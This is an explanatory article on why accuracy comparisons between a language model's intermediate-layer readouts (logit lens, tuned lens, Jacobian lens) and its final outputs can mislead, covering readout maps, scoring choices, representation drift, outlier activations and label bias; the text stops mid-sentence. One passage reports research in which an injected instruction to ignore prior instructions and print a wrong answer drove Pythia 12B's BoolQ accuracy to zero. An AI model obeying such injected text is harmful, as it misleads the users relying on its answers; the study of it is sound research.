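# Measurement errors in comparing a language model's layer readouts with its final outputs

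## Layer readouts, final outputs and what is compared

A language model computes its answer in stages called layers. A layer readout is an answer, or a probability distribution over possible answers, that researchers decode from an intermediate layer. The final output is what the complete model produces. Researchers compare the two to find out where in the network an answer forms and whether later layers improve it or make it worse.

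Sometimes the layer readout scores higher than the final output. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave the model GPT-J prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. It scored about 37% at the output and about 48% when they removed its late layers. The model may have had the right answer halfway through and then lost it, but the accuracy of a middle layer and the accuracy of the output are separate measurements that may not share a scale. Such comparisons are still common. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses layer readouts to find where the correct answer to a character-counting question gets suppressed.

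### From text to a next-token distribution

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through the layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The hidden state $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$.

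A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, never from later ones, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that, with $F_\ell$ for the combined update of one layer,

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

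After the last layer, $L$, the model has to turn this vector into a word. It first applies a normalization step (LayerNorm), which brings the entries of the vector to a standard mean and spread and then rescales them with learned weights. Then it multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

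$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It keeps the order of the logits, and its outputs are always positive and add up to one. So even a hidden state that the unembedding matrix can't meaningfully decode produces something that looks like a prediction.

The model computes a next-token distribution at every position in the text. To generate more than one token, it appends each chosen token to the input and runs again. "Final output" can therefore mean either a next-token distribution or the generated text, and the two can give different accuracies for the same model on the same questions.

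### The logit lens and early exit

The simplest layer readout reuses the model's own last step. Here are the final output, as a next-token distribution, and the readout known as the logit lens:

$$\text{final output:}\quad p_L = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(h_L)\,W_U\big)$$

$$\text{logit lens:}\quad p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

Only the subscript on the hidden state differs. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the substitution does. Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, the last hidden state equals $h_\ell$ plus all the later updates:

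$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L-1} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})$$

The logit lens gives the answer the network would produce if every layer after $\ell$ contributed nothing, so "removing the late layers" of GPT-J is the same operation as reading the model with the logit lens.

Stopping a model partway through its layers and answering from there is called early exit, which engineers first worked on to save computation. Belrose and colleagues mention two such systems, CALM and DeeBERT, which rest on the observation that for easy inputs the answer stops changing in early layers, so the model can skip the remaining ones with little loss of quality. Most early-exit methods change the training of the model or add trained components for decoding the intermediate states. The logit lens needs no training, so applying it to an existing model is easy and takes little compute, but nobody trained the model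 to have its middle layers read this way.

### Why it seemed to work

The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), which applied the output step to the intermediate layers of the largest version of GPT-2. That model has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The results were surprisingly readable. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, but the layers after them gave shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech, and then better ones. The distribution often came close to the final one well before the last layer. In a passage about a "model with 175 billion" parameters, the early guess after "175" was "million", and the later layers settled on a comma, so both the early guess and the final output were wrong.

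The logit lens applies a matrix fitted to the last layer to earlier layers, and nostalgebraist pointed out that the results need not make sense. A network could do exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors in some arbitrary way at each layer. The vectors would still hold all the information, but the logit lens would return garbage.

Two features of real transformers counteract this. The first is the residual connection. Since a layer adds to its input, it can very easily learn to leave the vector unchanged, and layers tend to keep a common coordinate system unless there is some reason to switch. The second is weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights. One change of size 4 incurs a penalty of 16, while four changes of size 1 incur a total penalty of 4, so training favours many small steps towards the output over a single jump.

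This is a plausibility argument, and nostalgebraist saw that it did not explain everything in the plots. If the hidden state moved gradually from input to output, early layers should resemble the input token, but in GPT-2 they almost never did. Another prompt repeated an earlier phrase, so the next word was obviously "plasma". The model predicted it correctly, but "plasma" ranked low in the layer readouts until the very last layers. The network must have held the word somewhere before then in order to copy it, so a low rank at a middle layer does not show that the network lacks the answer at that stage. In the post, nostalgebraist calls the lens a partial view, and a note added in 2021 mentions a variant of the decoder that helped a great deal with some other models.

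John Hewitt's undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that no simple rule carries a middle hidden state forward to the output. Each hidden state is a sum of contributions, but the later contributions depend on the earlier ones through non-linear functions, and through attention on what happens at other positions. On this view, the architecture gives no advance reason to treat a logit-lens reading as what the model is about to output, so the method has to be justified by its results. That seems right, and it matters especially for the accuracy comparison, since a drop in accuracy at the middle layers could come from the lens as easily as from the model.

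### One film review and five choices

Accuracy is the share of questions for which the chosen answer is correct. It is hard to interpret without the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% with two equally common answers and 25% with four. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) put four-option questions to four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and read the option letters at every layer with the logit lens. For Qwen3-4B on a set of common-sense questions, accuracy was 26% before layer 25, jumped to 87% at that layer and was 86% at the output. For Llama-3.1-8B on graduate-level science questions, it reached 41% at layer 23 and fell to 32% at the output. With 100 questions per test, each of these percentages has a standard error of up to five points, so the nine-point drop is at most suggestive.

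Chance level also puts the GPT-J figures in a different light. Halawi and colleagues averaged over fourteen datasets with between two and fourteen labels each, and guessing on all of them would average about 37%. The output thus scored about what guessing would. (This does not show that the model guessed. A model that copies the wrong labels on some datasets and answers well on others can land on the same average.)

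Any such percentage depends on what the model has computed and on at least five choices the experimenter makes. One prompt from the same experiments asks for the sentiment of the review "Saw how bad this movie was" and ends with "Answer:". The correct label is "Negative". Suppose an experimenter applies the logit lens to a middle layer at the final colon and takes whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" has the higher probability. The readout gives "Positive" 0.06 and "Negative" 0.04, so the question counts as wrong. The table changes one choice at a time. All the numbers are invented.

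| Choice | Changed to | Readout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout map | A learned translator before the unembedding matrix | "Positive" 0.10, "Negative" 0.25 | Right |
| Token position | The word "Answer", one token before the colon | "Positive" 0.0001, "Negative" 0.0002 | Right, by accident |
| Candidate tokens | "good" and "bad" | "good" 0.02, "bad" 0.05 | Right |
| Scoring rule | Highest token in the whole vocabulary | "the" 0.20 | Wrong |
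| Decision threshold | "Negative" against its own median over all reviews, 0.025 | "Negative" 0.04 | Right |

The network has done the same work in every row.

**The readout map** converts the hidden state into token scores. The logit lens assumes that the hidden state is already in the format the output layer expects, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. A tuned lens drops this assumption and applies a small trained map before the unembedding matrix. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports results for both on 204,800 tokens of text. At the sixth of twelve layers, the logit lens ranked the correct token first 8.6% of the time and the tuned lens 16.2%, while at the last layer both scored 39.0%. Both lenses read the same hidden states, so the 7.6-point gap at the sixth layer is due entirely to the readout.

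The map can even affect which layer looks best. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that, in several models, certain attributes were best predicted from the hidden states at an intermediate layer, but from the logits at the final layer.

**The token position** matters because the distribution at each position is over the next token. If a prompt ends in "Answer:", the distribution at the colon is over the label. At the word "Answer", the next token is the colon, so the label words get little probability, but software will still rank them. An experimenter who scores the final output from generated text may also be comparing different positions, because the answer may appear several tokens later.

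The choice of **candidate tokens** matters. A review can be labelled "Positive" or "Negative", but Halawi and colleagues also tried prompts with "good" and "bad", "Yes" and "No", and the numbers 5 and 0. Each word has its own column in the unembedding matrix and its own typical probability. Aravindan and Kejriwal found that the jump in their layer readouts was sharper when the options were labelled with letters or ordinary digits than with roman numerals.

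**The scoring rule** determines what counts as choosing an answer. Under option-restricted scoring, which Aravindan and Kejriwal use, the experimenter picks the highest-scoring of the listed options. Under a stricter rule, the correct label must beat every token in the vocabulary. In the example, "Negative" would be chosen under restricted scoring if its probability rose from 0.04 to 0.10, but it would still lose to "the" under the strict rule. Chance level is 50% under restricted scoring and practically zero under the strict rule, so a middle layer scored by one rule is not comparable to an output scored by the other.

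The comparison also depends on **the decision threshold**. The usual rule for two labels is to pick the more probable one. Halawi and colleagues instead counted a two-label question as right if the correct label had a higher probability than its own median over the dataset. They call the result calibrated accuracy. Threshold-corrected accuracy is a less ambiguous name, because the procedure moves the cut-off between the labels without making the probabilities more accurate. In the table, it marks as correct an answer that the plain comparison marks as wrong. If the middle layer leans towards "Positive" more than the output distribution does, the correction will help the middle layer more.

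An experimenter can and should make all five choices the same way for the layer and the output. The comparison is still uneven, because training fitted LayerNorm and $W_U$, which appear in both formulas above, to $h_L$. What they produce from $h_\ell$ depends on chance and the architecture.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the two groups, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The medical-statistics article *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits Hanley and McNeil (1982) with showing that this area is equivalent to a standard rank statistic, so only the order of the scores matters.

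Here the right cases are the negative reviews, and the score is the probability of "Negative". In a made-up example, two negative reviews score 0.04 and 0.03, two positive ones score 0.02 and 0.01, and the probability of "Positive" is 0.06 for all four. If we pick the more probable label for each review, we label all four positive and get 50% accuracy, which is chance. But both negative reviews score higher than both positive ones, so the AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at the median score of 0.025 would classify all four correctly. A middle layer with a higher AUROC than the output therefore orders the reviews better, but it may still mislabel more of them.

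## Why the output matrix can misread an earlier layer

To score a token, the model takes the dot product of the normalized hidden state and that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. The score is high when the two vectors point the same way. Training fitted the token vectors to last-layer states, but a middle layer may represent the same answer along different directions.

A two-dimensional example without the normalization step shows the problem. Suppose the vector for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the vector for "Rome" is (0, 1). The model's final hidden state is (2, 1) for a question whose answer is Paris and (1, 2) for one whose answer is Rome, so it answers both correctly. Suppose also that a middle layer holds the same two states rotated by 90 degrees, and that the later layers rotate them back.

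| Correct answer | Final state | Score for Paris, Rome | Middle state | Score for Paris, Rome | Logit-lens answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 1) | 2, 1 | (−1, 2) | −1, 2 | Rome |
| Rome | (1, 2) | 1, 2 | (−2, 1) | −2, 1 | Rome |

Accuracy falls from 100% at the output to 50% at the middle layer. The middle layer still contains the information, but recovering the answers requires a different readout map, such as one that first rotates the states back by the known angle. Moving the decision threshold doesn't help, because Rome scores 3 higher than Paris in both rows, so the AUROC is 0.5.

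### How middle states differ from final ones

Besides a rotation, hidden states can differ between layers by a constant offset, which is the simplest mismatch. The logit lens treats all later updates as zero, but their average may be far from zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that the network might depend on this average as a fixed correction, which the logit lens leaves out.

If the later layers add (3, 0) to every state in the example, the middle states are (−1, 1) and (−2, 2), and the logit lens again gives Rome for both questions. This error is milder than the one caused by the rotation, because Rome leads by 2 on the Paris question and by 4 on the Rome question. The two questions are therefore still ranked correctly, the AUROC is 1, and choosing Rome only when its lead exceeds 3 gets both answers right. Adding (3, 0) to the middle states also corrects the readout, and a learned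 constant is the first change that Belrose and colleagues make to the logit lens.

A constant can't undo a rotation. The general name for a change in the directions that hold the same content is representation drift. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer, which records how much each entry varies across inputs and which entries vary together. They then compared pairs of layers with a cosine similarity between the two matrices $A$ and $B$:

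$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

Here $\langle A, B\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator removes differences in overall size. In the Paris and Rome example, the two entries of the final state change in opposite directions from one question to the other, while those of the rotated state change in the same direction, so the similarity between the two layers is 0.

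In the language model Pythia 12B, the covariance matrices of two layers were less similar the further apart the layers were, and the covariance often changed sharply at the final layer. This is a problem for the logit lens, which applies the final layer's readout to all the earlier layers.

A constant offset doesn't change the similarity score. If we rotate the example by 180 degrees, the covariance stays the same and the score is 1, but the logit lens gets both questions wrong. So a high score doesn't prove that the output matrix can read a layer. In Pythia 12B, however, the score did track readability fairly well. Belrose and colleagues trained a small map for each layer to convert its states to the output format, and then applied each map to the other layers. The less similar the covariance of two layers, the more the predictions worsened when one layer's map was used on the other (a rank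 correlation of −0.78).

The smooth drift in Pythia 12B became visible only after Belrose and colleagues removed two dimensions. These two appear at layer 4 and vary so much more than the others that they dominate the covariance. Other researchers had already called such directions "rogue dimensions". Rogue dimensions tend to be spread unevenly across layers, so a readout that works with them present may fail on a layer without them, or vice versa.

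A related kind of outlier is large but varies little. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) traces a few enormous entries through LLaMA2-7B. They appear within layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then shrink. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a somewhat different account of the final layers. It reports that the residual stream carries most of these entries forward from early layers, but that the last two layers of a 40-layer LLaMA model generate new ones. On either account, the largest entries in the middle layers are not the ones that reach the output matrix.

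LayerNorm works badly on a state with a few huge entries because it divides every entry by the standard deviation, which the huge entries inflate. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant.

Take a state with the six entries (2, 1, −2, −1, 0, 0), where the first entry is the score for Paris and the second is the score for Rome. The standard deviation is 1.29, so after the division Paris leads by 0.77. Now replace the two zeros with 50 and −50. The standard deviation rises to 28.9 and the lead shrinks to 0.035. Dividing everything by the same number can't reverse an order, so Paris is still ahead. But if the learned constants happen to add 0.1 to Rome, Rome now wins, and it will win on every question whose lead has shrunk this far. The readout has become a constant answer. (Llama and Qwen models use a simpler normalization, RMSNorm, which has no added constant.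 There the division alone only flattens the probabilities.)

It is less clear how often this happens at the position where an experimenter reads the answer. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows the massive entries of a GPT model at the first token of the text, but experimenters read most answers at the last token.

### Failures in practice

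The logit lens does much worse on several other models than on GPT-2. Its inventor reported in 2021 that it failed to extract useful information from the GPT-Neo models. Belrose and colleagues report that it also does poorly on BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. This matters for the accuracy comparison because Halawi and colleagues' method relies on the logit lens and can't be applied to BLOOM or GPT-Neo without a better readout, so logit lens results come from the models on which it works.

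On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top logit-lens prediction in more than half of the layers is often the input token itself instead of a plausible next word. At the end of a prompt such as "Answer:", the readout would return the colon. This input-token echo is not exactly an error about the hidden state, which started out as the vector for that token and may still contain much of it, but it isn't a prediction of the next token either. If the correct label must beat the whole vocabulary, accuracy at such a layer is zero. Option-restricted scoring excludes the colon and ranks the labels by whatever small differences remain between them.

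A shared input and output matrix can't fully explain why BLOOM and OPT echo the input token. Both models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to score them at the output, so a vector that has hardly changed since the input would match its own token best. But GPT-2 shares its matrix in the same way, and its early layers almost never return the input token.

Even where the logit lens gives sensible output, it leaves a good deal unread. The gap between logit lens and tuned lens that *Darkness Visible* found at the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small appears at almost every other layer too. The figures are the share of tokens for which the correct next token ranked first in the whole vocabulary:

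| Layer (of 12) | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 6.7 |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.4 |
| 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 |

The gap between the logit lens and the tuned lens stays between about 6 and 8 points over the first nine layers. It then shrinks to zero at the last layer, as we should expect if the problem is format, because the final hidden state already fits the output matrix. The relative gap is largest in the early layers. The logit lens recovers a third as much as the tuned lens at layer 1 and about five sixths as much at layer 10.

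The table also shows that between layers 11 and 12, the logit lens improves by 4.6 points and the tuned lens by only 1.7. If the tuned lens is accurate, most of the logit lens's apparent progress in the last layer is a change of format. These figures come from a single-author preprint on one small model and one kind of text (Wikipedia articles), so the exact split may not carry over to larger models.

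### Which way the error runs

In the GPT-2 table, misreading can only lower the score, because the chance level over the whole vocabulary is almost zero. A low score at an early layer can mean that the layer lacks the information or that it holds the information in a format the output matrix can't read.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) gives an example of the second. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to count things in a short passage, answering questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" Garcia fitted a linear probe, here a regression that predicts the count from the hidden state. At layer 2 of 36, at the last token of the prompt, the rounded prediction was right for 96% of test prompts. At the same position, the logit lens's accuracy only began to improve around layer 22 and peaked at 41.6% at layer 26. The prompts in the two tests were not identical (the probe's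 prompts only had counts from 1 to 9), but the gap in accuracy is far too large for that to explain it.

The output matrix can miss information that an earlier layer encodes in a direction nearly at right angles to the matrix's token vectors. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Garcia compared the direction that encodes the count with the output matrix's vectors for number tokens and found an average absolute cosine of 0.016, against 0.013 for random directions. Reading the layer through the output matrix therefore reveals almost nothing about the count.

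Garcia then changed only the nine vectors for the digits 1 to 9 in the output matrix. The model's accuracy in choosing among these digits rose from 13.7% to 60.7%, although the hidden states did not change. Both the probe and the new digit vectors were trained on correct counts, so their accuracy shows that a suitable readout could recover the count, but not that the model was using it. Unlike in the Paris and Rome example, the later layers never fully convert the count into the output format, as shown by the final output's accuracy of only 38.6% on the prompts used for the logit lens.

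Someone who had only the logit lens would see 41.6% at layer 26 and 38.6% at the output, and might conclude that the last nine layers make the answer slightly worse. With 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so there may be no difference. The logit lens alone would also not reveal the much larger gap between what the hidden states contain and what either readout recovers.

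With a short list of answer options, the direction of the error is no longer fixed. Suppose that a readout recovers the layer's answer on some questions and picks at random among $k$ options on the rest. If $a$ is the accuracy of the answers the layer really holds and $m$ is the share of random picks, the measured accuracy is

$$a_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)\,a + \frac{m}{k}.$$

With two options and half of the questions misread, this gives:

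| Accuracy of the answers in the layer | Measured accuracy | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| 50% | 50% | none |
| 10% | 30% | +20 points |

Noise pulls every measured accuracy towards chance. A badly read early layer therefore looks worse than the final output when the output scores above chance, and better when the output scores below it. In the last row, the middle layer and the output may hold the same answers, with one in ten correct, but the middle layer will still appear 20 points more accurate.

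A model's outputs fall below chance accuracy when a prompt pushes it towards wrong answers. Belrose and colleagues added a message to the prompts of Pythia 12B that told it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 67.1% to 0.0%. A readout that gave random answers would be 50 percentage points more accurate than that output. False demonstrations can have a similar effect if the model copies the wrong labels, and early layers seemed more accurate than the final output in experiments with such demonstrations.

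Noise in a layer's readout can raise its average score over several datasets above chance. On a single dataset with evenly split labels, random picks can raise a poor score only to the chance level. But suppose the output scores 10% on one two-label dataset and 90% on another, for an average of 50%. If a middle layer holds the same answers, and its readout is pure noise on the first dataset but works on the second, the layer scores 50% and 90%, for an average of 70%. That is higher than both the output's average and chance, even though the layer's answers are no better than the output's. The 48% that GPT-J reached without its late layers is also an average over several datasets, so we need the score on each dataset to rule out noise.

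The argument so far assumes that misreading only adds noise. In principle, a mismatch could also reverse answers systematically and move a score from one side of chance to the other. The 180-degree turn reverses every answer, so a layer with 10% of its answers right would appear to have 90% right. This is easy to arrange in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle, as Garcia's random baseline shows. Unless something in training specifically pushes the two formats in opposite directions, a mismatch should obscure the answer far more often than reverse it.

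*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also provides some direct evidence for this. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues sorted the top logit-lens predictions by how common each token is in English Wikipedia. In early layers, most of the predictions came from outside the thousand most common tokens. They suggest this is probably because that group contains tens of thousands of tokens, far more than any other. Random draws from the vocabulary would also come mostly from this group.

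A misread layer can also give the same label for every question, as in the Rome example. Its accuracy then equals the share of questions for which that label is correct. If 70% of the reviews in a dataset are negative, a readout that always gives "Negative" scores 70%, so the relevant baseline is 70% rather than 50%.

### Keeping the last layer in the readout

If the covariance changes sharply at the final layer, an obvious repair is to let the final layer do its work. The extended logit lens does this. It takes the middle hidden state, skips the layers in between, runs the last transformer layer, and only then applies the normalization and the unembedding matrix:

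$$\text{extended logit lens:}\quad p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell + F_{\text{last}}(h_\ell))\,W_U\big)$$

How much it helps to keep the last layer depends on where the format changes. If the last layer makes the whole 90-degree turn in the Paris and Rome example, keeping it solves the problem completely. If nine layers each make 10 degrees of the turn, the plain logit lens can skip only one layer, because the Paris state gives the wrong answer once it is more than about 18 degrees out of place. Keeping the last layer then lets the lens read from just one layer earlier, because the last layer also needs its input in the format of the layer just before it.

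The results on real models fit the gradual picture better. Belrose and colleagues call the extended lens only partially successful on GPT-Neo. In their example from the 32-layer, 2.7-billion-parameter version, the readout gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with the last layer included. For a small BLOOM model, they measured perplexity, which is lower when the predictions give the correct tokens more probability. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens whether or not both kept the last layer, so keeping that layer does not replace a learned correction.

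The extended lens also has a drawback for testing whether late layers make answers worse, because it includes the last layer, which is one of the layers being tested. The last layer can change the answer, and its attention can bring in information from earlier positions. *Darkness Visible* examined 77,950 positions in GPT-2 Small where the text was highly predictable. The last layer's feed-forward network moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times. An experimenter who keeps the last layer therefore can't attribute the readout to the middle layer alone.

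*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which approximates all the later layers at once. The method measures how a small change in a middle hidden state alters the final hidden states at the same and later positions, then averages this effect over many prompts. It multiplies the middle state by the resulting matrix before decoding it. In the rotation example, that matrix would rotate the state back by 90 degrees, and both answers would be correct. In the example with the constant (3, 0), it would leave the state unchanged, because a constant doesn't affect how the output responds to small changes. The survey reports that the lens gives noisy results in early layers and works best in a middle range, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

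None of this settles why the logit lens works on GPT-2 and fails on GPT-Neo. Neighbouring layers seem to share most of their format. When Belrose and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia 6.9B, only removing the first seriously harmed performance. But the logit lens removes every later layer at once, so small differences in format add up. The training objective depends only on the final output, so it does not limit the total difference.

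The layer where outliers first appear also varies between models. Massive activations start at layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B. Logit-lens predictions varied more in quality from model to model than tuned-lens predictions did, even among the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which share an architecture, training data and code. A model's family therefore does not guarantee that its middle layers are readable.

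Some researchers deal with this by reading only late layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies the logit lens only to the last ten layers, where recognizable word fragments appear, and treats the result as a sign of what can be decoded rather than as causal evidence. This is a sensible way to check whether a word is present, but it isn't enough for comparing accuracy. Recognizable words at a layer don't show that the readout ranks the right answer above the wrong one, and the excluded layers may hold the answer in a form that the output matrix can't read.

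## Bias toward particular tokens and poorly calibrated confidence

Even when the output matrix can decode a middle layer, the resulting probabilities may be wrong in two ways. They may favour the same answer on every question, or they may be too high or too low for how often the answer is right. Papers call both "miscalibration". Of these errors, only a preference for one answer can change which answer ranks first, and therefore the accuracy.

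### One example with both faults

Suppose a readout labels statements "True" or "False", and half of the statements are true. Its log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "True" to the probability of "False". The usual rule picks "True" when the log-odds are positive, because "True" is then more probable. If the log-odds are 3 for every true statement and 1 for every false one, the readout picks "True" every time and scores 50%.

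As with the film reviews earlier, the log-odds rank the statements correctly, and only the cut-off is wrong. The median of the log-odds is 2, and an experimenter who picks "True" only above 2 gets every statement right. The error comes from label bias, a constant shift toward one label regardless of the input.

Suppose the experimenter instead treats the readout as overconfident and divides its log-odds by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 10 reduces the log-odds from 3 to 0.3 for true statements and from 1 to 0.1 for false ones. The probability of "True" then falls from 0.95 to 0.57 for true statements and from 0.73 to 0.52 for false ones. Both probabilities are still above one half, so the readout's answer is still "True" every time and its accuracy remains 50%.

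Both adjustments fit in one formula, where $z$ is the log-odds, $b$ the bias and $T$ the temperature:

$$z' = \frac{z - b}{T}$$

Subtracting $b$ can change the sign of the log-odds, and therefore the answer. Dividing by a positive $T$ never changes the answer, even with more than two options, because it keeps the logits in the same order. Neither adjustment changes the AUROC in this example, which stays at 1.

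If the bias differs between layers, accuracy will vary with it even when every layer separates the questions equally well. A difference in temperature does not affect accuracy, but it does affect plots of the correct answer's probability at each layer and early-exit systems that stop once confidence passes a set level.

### Token bias in bits

Label bias concerns a handful of answer words, but a readout can favour some tokens over others across the whole vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging. They took the probability of each token $v$ at every position in a large sample of text and computed its mean, once for the layer readout, $q_\ell(v)$, and once for the final output, $p(v)$. These averages are the marginal distributions. The readout is unbiased, in their sense, if the two averages agree for every token. To express the mismatch as one number, they used the Kullback–Leibler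 divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The divergence is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If the output gives two tokens an average probability of 0.5 each and the readout gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.74 bits.

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even though they kept the last transformer layer in the readout. Four bits means that the tokens the model outputs are, on a geometric average, 16 times less probable in the readout than in the final output, and five bits means 32 times less probable. The bias they measured between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which has about 75 times as many parameters, was hundreds of times smaller, at 0.0068 bits, or a typical difference of half a percent in probability.

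Belrose and colleagues see this bias as a reason not to interpret the sequence of readouts as a belief that improves with evidence. An observer should not be able to predict which way a rational forecaster's probabilities will move. But anyone who knows the bias of the logit lens can predict that the probability of certain tokens will rise by the last layer. A middle layer doesn't have to behave like a rational forecaster, but the bias affects how we should interpret its readout. If "Negative" gains probability between layer 15 and the output on every review, good or bad, the gain is not evidence that the later layers have recognized the bad ones.

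The figure in bits does not translate directly into lost accuracy, because option-restricted scoring depends only on the ratio of the labels' probabilities. If the readout makes "True" and "False" both sixteen times less probable, their log-odds stay the same. If it does this only to "False", the log-odds shift by 2.8 towards "True", which is more than the shift of 2 that made the readout fail in the example. Under the strict rule, where the label must beat every token in the vocabulary, even an equal reduction in both labels' probabilities can reduce the layer's accuracy to zero.

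An unbiased readout is not necessarily a good one. A readout that ignored the text and returned the average distribution $p(v)$ at every position would have zero bias. Bias is also measured against the model's own output, which may itself favour a label.

### Frequent tokens in the first layers

Tuned-lens readouts of a model's earliest layers are biased toward common tokens. Gupta and colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages that broke off at random points, and recorded the top prediction for the next token at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but about 33% at the output. By the output, the model had replaced almost 80% of those first-layer predictions.

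Their explanation is that a model with little information about the context does best to guess a common token, since the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. After more layers of attention, the state at the last position contains more information about the context, and rarer tokens start to appear among the top predictions.

This share is a different quantity from the bias in bits. The readout that ignores the text and returns the average distribution has zero bias, but its top prediction is the most common token at every position, so the ten most common tokens would make up 100% of its top predictions. Counting only the top token ignores how small its lead in probability may be. A share of 75% at the first layer is therefore compatible with a nearly unbiased distribution, and Belrose and colleagues found much less bias with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

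The pattern also depends on the readout, since the logit lens mostly gave uncommon tokens at these layers. So "early layers guess common words" describes what a tuned lens decodes from the early layers of these models.

A preference between answer words can last much longer. Gupta and colleagues also followed the two labels of a sentiment task through the layers of Pythia-6.9B. On average, "positive" ranked ahead of "negative" until the last layer. They found similar preferences in other models, including extreme ones in GPT2-XL. On multiple-choice questions, some middle layers favoured option A. If "positive" led on every review, each middle layer would score 50% on a balanced set, and the last layer would appear to do all the classification. Average ranks don't show how many reviews follow the average, so the size of the effect on accuracy is unknown. But the ranking is reason enough to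 check for label bias before concluding that the last layer determines the answer.

### Removing the bias

Contextual calibration (Zhao et al., 2021) estimates the bias by running the same prompt with a content-free input such as "N/A" in place of the real question and recording the probability of each label. Any preference among the labels in this run can't come from the question. The experimenter then divides each label's probability on a real question by its content-free probability and rescales the results to add up to one. For two labels, this means subtracting the content-free log-odds from the log-odds on the real question.

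In the example, the correction works perfectly if "N/A" gives log-odds anywhere between 1 and 3. If "N/A" gives 0.5, the corrected log-odds are 2.5 and 0.5, and the readout still picks "True" every time. The method therefore depends on the content-free input being neutral, but "N/A" in place of a film review might well look like a bad review. To apply the method to a middle layer, an experimenter has to read the content-free prompt at that same layer, because the bias at the output may be quite different.

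Halawi and colleagues credit the same work for their threshold-corrected accuracy, but they estimate the bias from the questions instead of a content-free input. A label passes if its probability is above that label's median across the questions.

If the probabilities of the two labels add up to one, this rule amounts to choosing an answer, because exactly one label is above its median. If the experimenter computes the probabilities over the whole vocabulary, both labels can be above their medians at once, or both can be below. Suppose both medians are 0.02, and a middle layer gives the labels probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04 on one question and 0.010 and 0.008 on another. The first question counts as right and the second as wrong, whatever the correct labels are. The score then partly reflects how much total probability the layer gives the two labels, which pulls it towards 50%. Using the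 log-odds avoids this problem.

Halawi and colleagues follow a similar procedure for tasks with more than two labels. The median would be too lenient a cut-off for these tasks, because an uninformative readout gives the correct label a probability above that label's median half the time, and so would score 50% even with ten labels. With $k$ equally common labels, each label is correct for one question in $k$, so a suitable cut-off is the value that the label's probability exceeds on one question in $k$. For four labels this is the 75th percentile, and an uninformative readout scores 25%, the chance level.

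Several labels can still pass on the same question, or none. A version that always gives exactly one answer $\hat{y}$ subtracts each label's typical value from its log-probability and picks the largest result:

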